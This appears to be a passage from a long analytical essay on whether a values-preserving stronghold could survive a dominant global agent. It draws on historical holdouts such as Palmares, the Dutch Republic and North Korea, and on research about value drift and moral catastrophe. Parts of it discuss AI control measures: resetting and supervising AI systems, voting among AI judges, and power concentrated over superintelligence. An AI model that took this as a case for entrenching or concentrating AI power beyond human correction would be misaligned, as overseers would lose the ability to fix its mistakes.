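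Similar treaties worked better elsewhere. The British made peace with communities of escaped slaves in Jamaica in 1739, and the Dutch did the same with the Ndyuka in Suriname in 1760. Both peoples still exist. But they too had to agree to return new runaways, so they kept their own freedom partly by helping to enforce the slavery they had escaped. A global agent might well offer a stronghold the same terms, since a free territory troubles its neighbours most by taking in refugees.

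Palmares also kept slaves. According to colonial accounts, people who came voluntarily were free, while those whom raiders took from plantations remained slaves until they earned their freedom. Most of these accounts come from people who wanted to destroy Palmares, so they are not very reliable.

### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch Republic lasted much longer. The Dutch revolt against Spain began in 1568, Spain recognised the Republic's independence in 1648, and a French invasion ended it in 1795. In 1579 its founding provinces agreed that nobody should be persecuted for their religion.

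Many foreign thinkers took advantage of this. Descartes spent most of his last two decades there, and John Locke lived there in exile from 1683 to 1689. In 1638 a printer in Leiden published Galileo's last great book, which the Inquisition would not have allowed in Italy. After Louis XIV withdrew toleration from French Protestants in 1685, perhaps 35,000 to 50,000 of them moved to the Republic, and Dutch presses supplied France with books its censors had banned. The Republic was divided, so a printer who got into trouble in one town could often work in the next.

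The Dutch Republic had about two million people, while France had about twenty million. It survived through wealth, water defences and allies. Elizabeth I of England sent several thousand soldiers in 1585, when the Dutch revolt against Spain was close to defeat. In 1672 France, England and two German prince-bishops attacked together, and the Dutch stopped the French army by flooding a strip of their own country. That gave them time to find help. The Holy Roman Emperor joined the war on their side, and so did Spain, which had fought the Dutch for eighty years but now feared France more. England made peace in 1674.

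The flooded land is an encouraging example of defence dominance, because it let a small army hold back a much larger one. But it only delayed the attackers, and the Republic needed help from other great powers to make use of the delay. A holdout against a global agent would have no other great powers to ask for help.

Dutch tolerance had limits, even at home. Catholics could not worship in public. Amsterdam imprisoned the freethinker Adriaan Koerbagh for his writings, and he died in prison in 1669. The authorities banned Spinoza's *Theological-Political Treatise* in 1674. The Republic behaved far worse abroad. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands for their nutmeg and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. Dutch ships carried more than half a million Africans across the Atlantic, over ten times the number of French Protestants the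 Republic took in. While the Dutch held Pernambuco, they also sent two expeditions against Palmares.

The Republic's treatment of European exiles made it look like a stronghold of benevolent values, but the people enslaved on Dutch ships would have called it the opposite. Few of its citizens seem to have seen a contradiction, which is the kind of blindness Williams warns about. Still, the ideas it sheltered spread. Locke returned to England and published his most important works, and later campaigners used arguments about natural liberty against slavery.

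### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

National flags protected the Atlantic slave trade much as borders protect an enclave. A British warship that searched a French or American ship without permission risked a war.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape describe Britain's effort to end the slave trade as the most expensive international moral action in modern history. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. Parliament then banned the trade, in two acts of 1806 and 1807, and people in Britain expected other countries to follow. Few did, and whenever a government agreed to stop the trade, slavers switched to another country's flag. They still shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade between 1811 and 1850. Slavers could escape the Royal Navy because power was divided among many states, the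 same condition that let Gibbon's dissident escape a tyrant.

According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Britain's anti-slavery patrols used over 14% of its fleet at their peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. That is about one person for every fourteen whom slavers shipped between 1811 and 1850. The trade ended when the main buyers stopped buying. France freed its slaves in 1848, Brazil began to enforce a ban in 1850, and Cuba did so in 1867. Britain coerced Brazil and Cuba into acting, in Brazil's case partly through a short war. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. This fits with the patrols' poor record because pressure on governments achieved much more than chasing ships.

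About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape estimate its economic cost at 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years.

| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Share of British national income per year |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic, legal and naval costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Loss of the slave trade and of supplies to slavers | 0.55% |
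| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Loss of sugar shipping | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |
| Total | 1.78% |

The separate items add up to 1.95%. The difference between that sum and the total is exactly the figure for exports to West Africa, so the total probably counts those exports as part of the slave trade.

Policing other countries accounted for less than 3% of the total cost. Nearly all the rest came from Britain giving up its own profits from slavery. Stopping a wrong elsewhere may therefore be quite cheap for a dominant power compared with ending its own part in it. This is fairly good news for anyone who hopes a decent majority will act against cruel enclaves, as long as the majority doesn't trade with them.

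The abolitionists' motives are less encouraging. Kaufmann and Pape find that they acted less from concern for foreigners than from a religious and political desire to clean up British society, and that they succeeded partly because the main political factions needed their votes. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that hardly any society cares enough about outsiders to make large sacrifices only for their sake. If so, people a hundred light years from an atrocity would probably not sacrifice much to end it unless they felt implicated.

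The campaign also had unplanned effects. A quarrel with France over searches at sea pushed Britain towards an alliance with Russia, which helped cause the Crimean War. British bases in West Africa later became possible entry points for the European conquest of the interior. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) judges the campaign largely successful but finds that correcting its errors had extremely far-reaching effects. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

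### North Korea

North Korea has about 0.3% of the world's people and a much smaller share of its wealth. In 2014 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that the North Korean government was committing a wide range of crimes against humanity, and estimated that the government held 80,000 to 120,000 people in political prison camps. The commission's chairman compared these crimes to those of the Nazis, apartheid South Africa and the Khmer Rouge, according to *UN says rights deteriorated in N.Korea in last decade*.

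For *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed 314 people who had left the country. The report finds at least four political prison camps still operating, at least six new laws that extend the death penalty, and public executions for distributing foreign media. The office knows of no case in which the state has held anyone accountable. Former prisoners did report slightly less violence by guards, and the state seems to punish the relatives of accused people less consistently than before. Overall, though, the office concluded that "No other population is under such restrictions in today's world" (quoted in BBC's *North Korea executing more people for sharing foreign films and TV*).

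Outside pressure on North Korea in 2026 consisted mostly of requests. Elizabeth Salmón, the UN's special rapporteur on the country, asked it to suspend executions (Kim, 2026, *UN special envoy calls for North Korea to declare moratorium*). On 18 November a UN committee condemned its human rights abuses for the 22nd year running, by 95 votes to 14 with 58 abstentions. IANS's *UN committee adopts North Korean human rights resolution for 22nd year* (2026) notes that the United States abstained for the first time, because the text mentioned the International Criminal Court.

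Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason nobody does more. In September 2026 a North Korean minister told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was "permanently fixed", according to Human Rights Watch's *South Korea Should Center Rights in North Korea Policy* (2026). North Korean officials have often cited Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and whose ruler was overthrown in 2011 after NATO bombed his forces.

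But North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, decades after it built the first camps. Chinese troops saved the state in 1950, China has had a treaty to defend it since 1961, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul long before the country had a bomb. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the country's main nuclear site but chose to negotiate, partly because a war would have killed so many people in the South. Nuclear weapons made North Korea safer from invasion, but no government had been preparing to invade to help the prisoners.

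In this case, a poor country with a tiny share of the world's resources has deterred a superpower for decades, so a benevolent stronghold might manage it too. But the government reports spending nearly 16% of its budget on the military, while more than 40% of the population is undernourished. A community that had to live like this to stay independent would lose much of what it was trying to protect.

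North Korea's border has become almost as important as its bombs. South Korea received about 1,400 refugees from the North in 2014 and 236 in 2024. Global Issues' *Fate unknown of many returned to DPR Korea from China* (2026) reports that China has also sent people back by force, and that UN experts had no information about what had happened to them. China is far more powerful than Gibbon's dependent kings, but like them it has handed fugitives back.

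### When outsiders used force against atrocities

Kaufmann and Pape list several occasions when states declined to make sacrifices for moral goals. The United States did not bomb Auschwitz, it left Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers, and "no one did anything to save Cambodia". The last example is not quite right, because Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge within weeks. By then the regime had caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people in less than four years. But Vietnam acted mainly to stop attacks on its own territory, so the invasion would not meet Kaufmann and Pape's definition of a moral action.

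Two other interventions of the 1970s were similar. India defeated the Pakistani army in what is now Bangladesh in 1971, after millions of refugees had crossed its border, and Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in 1979 after Ugandan troops had invaded it. India, Vietnam and Tanzania each had their own reasons to fight, and each faced a neighbour without nuclear weapons. An enclave around another star would send few refugees and might raid nobody, so its neighbours would lack those reasons to intervene.

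Outsiders with no such stake often did very little. In 1994 the UN cut its force in Rwanda from about 2,500 to a few hundred during a genocide that killed well over half a million people.

The Bosnian town of Srebrenica shows that relying on an outside guarantee can be dangerous, because the guarantee can make a community look safer than it is. The UN declared the town a "safe area" in 1993, and its defenders agreed to give up some of their weapons. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took the town from a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers and killed about 8,000 men and boys.

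### Which states disappear

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often small powers survive. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal follows roughly 200 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. About a third of them disappeared, most by violence.

Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were in the greatest danger. Both rivals may prefer the state to stay independent, but each may fear that the other will seize it, and so has a reason to seize it first. Prussia, Russia and Austria divided Poland in this way before the period Fazal studies. The same kind of great-power rivalry that saved the Dutch Republic destroyed Poland, so a stronghold can't count on rivalry between its neighbours to protect it.

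Violent state death became rare after 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States was able and willing to support. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. A very strong power can therefore make small states safer if it chooses to. Russia's attempt to conquer large parts of Ukraine since 2022 suggests that the norm is weaker than it looked when Fazal wrote.

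Fazal also points out that states which no longer annex their neighbours can replace their neighbours' governments instead. If a hostile power chose a stronghold's rulers, the stronghold could keep its name, its borders and its seat at international meetings, but it would have lost the values it existed to protect.

### Divided Europe and the movement of ideas

Historians have tested Gibbon's other claim, that division helps dissidents, mostly by asking why modern science and industry began in Europe. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) argues that Europe benefited because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. At its height, Rome ruled around four fifths of Europe's people, and no later state ruled more than about a fifth for long.

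Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) explains how this might have helped. Thinkers who offended one ruler could move or publish elsewhere, and rulers competed to attract the famous ones. But Mokyr does not think political division was enough. European scholars also shared Latin, a postal network and a habit of reading each other's work, so an idea tolerated in one small state could reach the whole continent. A holdout so distant that radio messages take decades to arrive, or one that jams all messages for its own safety, would be politically separate but would miss most of this exchange.

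In *Creativity over Time and Space* (2022), Michel Serafinelli and Guido Tabellini matched thousands of notable Europeans born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries with the cities where they were born and died. They found that cities that governed themselves and protected economic and political freedoms produced and attracted more of these people. City size and wages did not predict where they clustered. The same local conditions may have produced both the freedom and the talent, so this doesn't prove that self-government was the cause.

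Censorship still did damage in a divided Europe. In *Freedom of the Press?* (2021), Sascha Becker, Francisco Pino and Jordi Vidal-Robert found that Catholic bans reduced the printing of forbidden authors and slowed the spread of knowledge. A haven such as the Dutch Republic could keep a banned book in print but might not get it to most of the people who would have read it.

### Refuge, example or armed help

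These free territories had different effects on people outside them. Palmares and the Dutch Republic clearly did good as refuges. Thousands of people lived freer lives because they could go there, whatever happened to the territories later.

Cases of holdouts persuading others by example are much harder to find. Britain renounced the slave trade, but for decades its example persuaded few of its competitors. The contrast between North and South Korea has been one of the starkest in the world since the 1970s, yet the North's government has not softened. It executes people for sharing South Korean films, so it evidently fears the comparison. This fits Caplan's point that a regime can weaken the example by closing its borders.

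Armed help from allies decided whether a holdout lasted. The Dutch had English and later imperial troops, North Korea had Chinese troops, and Palmares, which had no ally, fell. These cases are few and hand-picked, but the pattern is bad for a stronghold facing a global agent, because allies are the one form of protection it would certainly lack.

Survivorship bias makes the record look better than it is. People remember Palmares because it lasted nearly ninety years, but colonists destroyed most settlements of escaped slaves in Brazil much sooner, and many left hardly any trace. Fazal's list partly avoids this bias by including states that failed, but it covers only states that others recognised, which excludes Palmares. The bias also affects cruel holdouts. North Korea is well known because it has survived, so its survival is weak evidence of how often such regimes last.

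No recorded empire controlled the whole world, either. Perhaps the nearest comparison is a group trapped inside a closed country, such as Japan's hidden Christians. The Tokugawa government banned Christianity throughout Japan in 1614 and soon closed the country to almost all foreigners. Tens of thousands of people kept the faith in secret, without priests, for about 250 years. In 1865, after foreign pressure opened several ports, some of them revealed themselves to a French missionary in Nagasaki. The authorities responded by exiling more than 3,000 believers, and stopped enforcing the ban only in 1873, after Western governments protested.

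## Whether a stronghold's values would stay good

Japan's hidden Christians kept their faith for about 250 years, but the faith changed. They had no priests, so parents taught the prayers orally, and in time hardly anyone understood the Latin and Portuguese words. After the ban ended, thousands of believers joined the Catholic Church, but thousands of others refused because they wanted to keep the religion as their parents had practised it.

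A stronghold that survived every attack could still fail if its members gradually stopped holding the founders' values. It could also fail if those values were wrong from the start and its members preserved them perfectly. Precautions against drift can make such a mistake harder to correct.

### How machines could preserve values

Storing a description of the founders' values is the easy part. Computers can keep copies in many places, compare them and replace any that are damaged. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that the chance of random damage changing most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Calculations can be protected in a similar way if several machines do each step and pass on the most common answer. For a calculation with w steps, the total work grows only in proportion to w log w, which is manageable even when w is huge.

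A written description of values will not cover every new situation, so the founders might instead store digital copies of their own brains, or AI systems that had questioned them at length about difficult cases. When a hard question came up centuries later, the community would start a fresh copy, tell it the relevant facts and ask for a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

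A fresh copy has no time to drift before it is asked the question, but the briefing itself might change its views. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests briefing several copies in different ways, letting some of them advise on how to brief the others, and then having them all discuss the answer. If their rulings depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, the community would know something was wrong.

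A stronghold could frequently reset the AI systems that did everyday work to a well-tested state. Systems whose jobs needed long experience couldn't be reset as often, so supervisors with less exposure to the same material would watch them and stop anything catastrophic. Testers could also put copies of the systems through simulated crises. If an argument kept corrupting the judges, a very cautious community could hide it from them or give up philosophy altogether. If careful reflection leads everyone to the same moral conclusions, a community could keep different ones only by refusing to reflect.

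Voting removes most random errors. Suppose each judge is wrong in 1% of decisions, independently of the others. Five judges give a wrong majority only when at least three of them err on the same decision. There are ten ways to pick three judges out of five, so the chance is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000. The last column of the table assumes instead that a tenth of each judge's errors come from a blind spot shared by all the judges.

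| Number of judges | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Extra judges soon stop helping if they share errors, and five judges who shared all their errors would be no better than one. Copies of a single founder would share nearly everything, including her prejudices. Giving the copies slightly different experiences, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, would not remove a prejudice she already had when she was copied.

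A community that made ten important decisions a year and got only one in 100,000 wrong would still make about 100 wrong decisions in a million years. Most would do limited harm if later judges could overturn them, but a wrong decision about how to choose the judges might be permanent.

*AGI and Lock-in* considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. It makes this claim less confidently than its claim about storage, because a mind running on a computer that works perfectly can still change its values when it learns something true. A rule about "persons", for example, might come to mean something else once new kinds of mind existed.

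A stronghold might also commit a grave wrong by using this method to keep its values good. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that repeatedly resetting human minds, or testing them in some of these ways, would raise severe ethical problems, and AI systems may matter morally too.

### How human communities change

A community without such machines has to rely on parents and teachers. If each generation kept 99% of its parents' commitments and never recovered the rest, about 67% would remain after 1,000 years (40 generations) but less than 2% after 10,000. Real communities can recover lost commitments from old books, though they may interpret them differently than their ancestors did.

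MacAskill expects technology to remove much of this drift. People might live indefinitely, choose their children's preferences, or alter their minds so that they could never doubt a particular belief. A community under threat would have a strong reason to encourage such changes, because they would keep its members from betraying it. But it would lose the people most likely to notice its mistakes. Max Planck thought science usually progresses because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may similarly need new minds whose values nobody has tried too hard to shape.

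Openness could also put a stronghold's values at risk. One commenter on the online essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* argues that large, loose communities without strong boundaries are always open to capture by fads or charismatic leaders. The commenter's example is effective altruism, which has had a high turnover of leaders and a lot of money available to whoever gains influence. A stronghold with 1% of the cosmos would offer far more to anyone who gained influence over it.

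Isolation would keep most of those people out, but a siege could also change the community's values. *AGI and Lock-in* lists hunger among the things that alter people's goals. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) gives the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments closed borders that separated families, imposed quarantines and decided which patients to treat first. Many people came to see these measures as morally necessary, although they conflicted with earlier ideas about consent and equality. Most of the restrictions ended within a few years, but a siege by an immortal ruler might never end, and children born during it would know only the emergency rules.

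Machines that enforce good behaviour might weaken people's own wish to behave well. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population that includes selfish people and people who cooperate if others do. Some of them use AI that prevents them from cheating, which makes their promises credible and leads the conditional cooperators to cooperate. But in the model this also gives selfish people a material advantage, so the share of cooperators falls over time and people eventually stop using the AI. If people can refuse to deal with one another, cooperation can last without this decline, but it isn't guaranteed to. This is only a model, but after generations of compulsory enforcement, a stronghold's people might behave honestly only because machines made them.

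### Whether the founders' values deserve to last

Williams calls a society's wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious, large in scale, and the responsibility of many people. Serious wrongdoing is closer to killing or enslaving people than to insulting them. Good intentions don't excuse it. Some Nazis may have sincerely believed that they were improving the world, but Williams holds that their lives were still moral disasters.

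Williams's first argument is historical. Crusaders, inquisitors and colonisers often took pride in what they did, and Williams doubts that so many people were only pretending to care about justice. The Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Nearly every society has had moral blind spots, so it would be surprising if ours were the first without any. Williams adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

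The second argument is that small chances of catastrophic mistakes can add up to a large one. A society can be wrong about who matters morally, what harms them, which promises bind, how to share resources, how to punish, when to help strangers, and what it owes to later generations. Suppose someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that their society is not making a catastrophic mistake. The chance that it is making none is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so the chance that it is making at least one is about 54%.

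The result depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If a society would make either all of them or none, the chance of at least one would be only 5%, but a society that made one would make all 15. If a society could make at most one of them, the chance would be 75%. Williams thinks the true figure is higher than 54%, because a full list would be much longer than 15 and many of the possibilities exclude each other. For example, a society might punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both in the same case. It might also be wrong about something that nobody has thought of.

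To be 90% sure that their stronghold would preserve no catastrophe, founders would need to be about 99.3% sure of their answer to each of the 15 questions. If they are only 95% sure of each answer and freeze their practices forever, the stronghold will more likely than not preserve a grave wrong. It would then fit the definition of a malevolent stronghold, even if its founders were kind. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar case, in which AI systems built in 2026 give too little weight to digital minds. By 2050 people recognise the mistake, but the systems are too entrenched to change.

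Williams assumes that there are moral facts, which some people deny. A commenter on an online defence of Williams argues that later societies may judge ours harshly, but not from a uniquely correct standpoint. A founder who agreed with the commenter could still not want to build something they would find horrifying after learning more.

Caution is not enough, because avoiding one mistake can lead to the opposite one. A country that avoids unjust wars, for example, may fail to rescue people from tyrants. Williams recommends speeding up moral and scientific progress, and keeping society flexible and rich enough to act on what it learns. He also proposes saving money for moral emergencies, so that a society could compensate its victims. A besieged stronghold would find much of this difficult, because survival would take most of its resources.

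A stronghold could at least avoid making its laws too hard to change. In 1861, the US Congress tried to prevent a civil war by passing the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Too few states ratified it. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have turned out to be wrong.

### When confidence becomes fanaticism

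The founders of a stronghold might come uncomfortably close to all three marks of fanaticism in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*: certainty, hatred of an enemy and a willingness to use any means. They would be sure enough of their values to want to protect them for billions of years. They would have an enemy that really was hostile or indifferent to what they cared about. If they relied on deterrence, they would be ready to cause terrible destruction.

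None of this would make the founders fanatics. The essay's example of strong conviction without fanaticism is Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence. Founders could ask what evidence would change their minds, whether they cared about the ruler's subjects as much as their own people, and what they would refuse to do even to survive. Having no answer to the first or last question would be a reason to worry. Their descendants would need to ask the same questions, because people who grow up hearing that they are the last good society may find it hard to believe they are doing anything terrible.

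### Good values or divided power

People who worry about future tyrannies disagree about whether to put good people in charge or to stop anyone from having too much power. In one online dispute, those who favour limiting power argue that no powerful agent can be relied on to stay benevolent, because its values might always drift. They say other people could guard against this only if they could influence the agent against its will, which would mean having power themselves. They think the Mongol conquests and European colonialism happened mainly because the conquerors were so much stronger, whatever their ideology.

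The other side replies that wars are more likely between rivals of similar strength. The United States was far stronger than any rival from about 1990 to 2015, and this side counts those years among the most peaceful in modern history. The same years included the genocide in Rwanda and the massacre at Srebrenica, so American dominance did not protect everyone. But it did far less harm than Nazi dominance of Europe, and this side concludes that the values of whoever holds power matter most.

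Seth Herd goes further in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where he imagines one person in full control of artificial superintelligence (ASI). He argues that rulers have usually behaved badly because they had rivals, feared death and depended on flatterers. A ruler with complete security and an honest, brilliant adviser would have no such pressures and would probably become better over the centuries. Herd gives a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome and a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible one, but stresses that he is very unsure. He thinks spreading advanced AI widely is more dangerous, because defenders would have to be able to stop every new weapon anyone invented.

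Herd developed this argument in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, a debate with a writer called cousin_it, who answers that defences improve along with weapons, so taking over the world stays difficult. A commenter objects that moral progress often comes from hardship and that comfort makes people complacent. The commenter compares Herd's ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never has to grow up. Herd admits that a basically good ruler might make a huge moral mistake and never correct it, for example by failing to recognise that some AI systems can suffer. Herd thinks he and cousin_it agree that people should avoid both extremes if they can.

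If Herd is right about the effects of security, the constant threat from a stronger power would tend to make a stronghold's leaders worse people. The global ruler, safe from everyone, might slowly improve while the people resisting him became harsher.

If the other side is right, a stronghold is useful partly because it divides power in the world. But its leaders might still have almost unlimited power inside it. Dividing that power would guard against one leader going bad, though it would not correct a mistake that the whole community shared.

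### Staying stable while correcting mistakes

Madison held more than a hundred people in slavery and never freed most of them. If a court in 1865 had consulted fresh copies of him, they might well have rejected the amendment that abolished slavery, however often the court restarted them. *AGI and Lock-in* lists, as one warning sign of drift, that a less-informed version of a judge, given a fair summary, feels sure that the later version has broken a rule it never wanted broken. Many genuine moral discoveries would produce the same sign. *AGI and Lock-in* says that its methods could block reflection as well as corruption, and expresses the hope that most institutions would want to allow reflection.

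A simple model shows what a community gains by allowing change. Let a be the chance per century that the community corrects a wrong practice, and b the chance per century that it abandons a right practice for a wrong one. The share of practices that are wrong eventually settles at b/(a + b), because at that point practices go wrong as often as others get corrected. The illustrative numbers below are for a community with 15 independent practices, whose founders have a 95% chance of being right about each.

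| Policy | Chance per century of correcting a wrong practice | Chance per century of corrupting a right one | Long-run share of practices that are wrong | Chance that at least one of 15 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 0 | 0 | 5% | 54% |
| Slow change | 2% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 52% |
| Fast change | 20% | 1% | 4.8% | 52% |
| Fast change, better judgement | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 7% |
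| Fast change, worse judgement | 20% | 5% | 20% | 96% |

In the long run, the outcome depends on how well the community tells improvements from corruptions, not on how fast it changes. If the founders are right 95% of the time, allowing change helps only if their descendants are more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong practice as to corrupt a right one. That standard is demanding enough to make freezing look better than one might expect. But founders may overrate themselves, and if they are right only 80% of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 4.

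The model also assumes that every mistake is reversible. If the community voted to ban all further change, its remaining mistakes would become permanent, so it should protect its procedure for changing its mind more strongly than any particular conclusion. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the difficulty that choosing a procedure is itself a moral choice and may be wrong. The paper favours treating values as an ongoing process that can revise even its own basic concepts. A stronghold that fully accepted this would have no fixed standard for judging whether a change in its values was a discovery or a corruption.

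If some values are going to be locked in anyway, MacAskill prefers ones that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a critical blog post that quotes this passage, complains that he neglects conscience. This matters for a stronghold because the first person to notice a wrong that everybody shares will disagree with everyone else. Protecting that person's right to refuse and to argue may do more good than any official programme of reflection.

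Founders could also spread the risk by creating several strongholds with different values. *Resilience via fragmented power*, an essay on the EA Forum, suggests that a variety of societies could persist in space if distance kept them apart and defenders had the advantage. If there were five strongholds, each with an independent 46% chance of containing no moral catastrophe, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one was free of catastrophe, but also about a 98% chance that at least one contained one. The expected share of strongholds free of catastrophe would still be 46%. Founders from the same century would probably share many blind spots, so the five might be much less varied than they looked.

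Variety helps most if the communities can learn from each other. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) warns that in a world of many self-governing communities, each might seal itself off to protect its culture. Good and bad societies would then exist side by side forever, with nothing to favour the better ones. Contact with outsiders has sometimes ended terrible customs, as when the British East India Company banned the burning of widows in India. But the Company was also a conqueror, and a stronghold would have good reason to fear moral reform imposed that way.

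A right of exit could also help a community notice its own mistakes, because a rush to leave would be a warning to those who stayed. This right works badly if the only place to go is the ruler's territory, where conditions may be worse. Exit can also make reform less likely, because the people who most dislike a practice may leave instead of campaigning against it. With several strongholds, dissenters could at least move to another and criticise the first from there.

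Outside critics can notice what insiders have stopped seeing, but some criticism is worthless. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of its writers agrees that Western thought has blind spots, but objects to critics who treat every appeal to evidence as a disguised use of power, because no evidence could answer them. A hostile ruler might also send arguments designed to divide a stronghold or make it surrender.

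Ramsahoye calls this conflict the "symmetry problem". Closed borders and filtered messages protect a community from takeover, but they also trap its members and keep out ideas that could correct it. Opening everything frees the members and lets those ideas in, but exposes the community to takeover. Ramsahoye concludes that a middle way can work only if the community can be selective about what it keeps out, and leaves open whether that is possible. Whoever does the selecting would have to judge each argument by the same values that the argument might show to be wrong.
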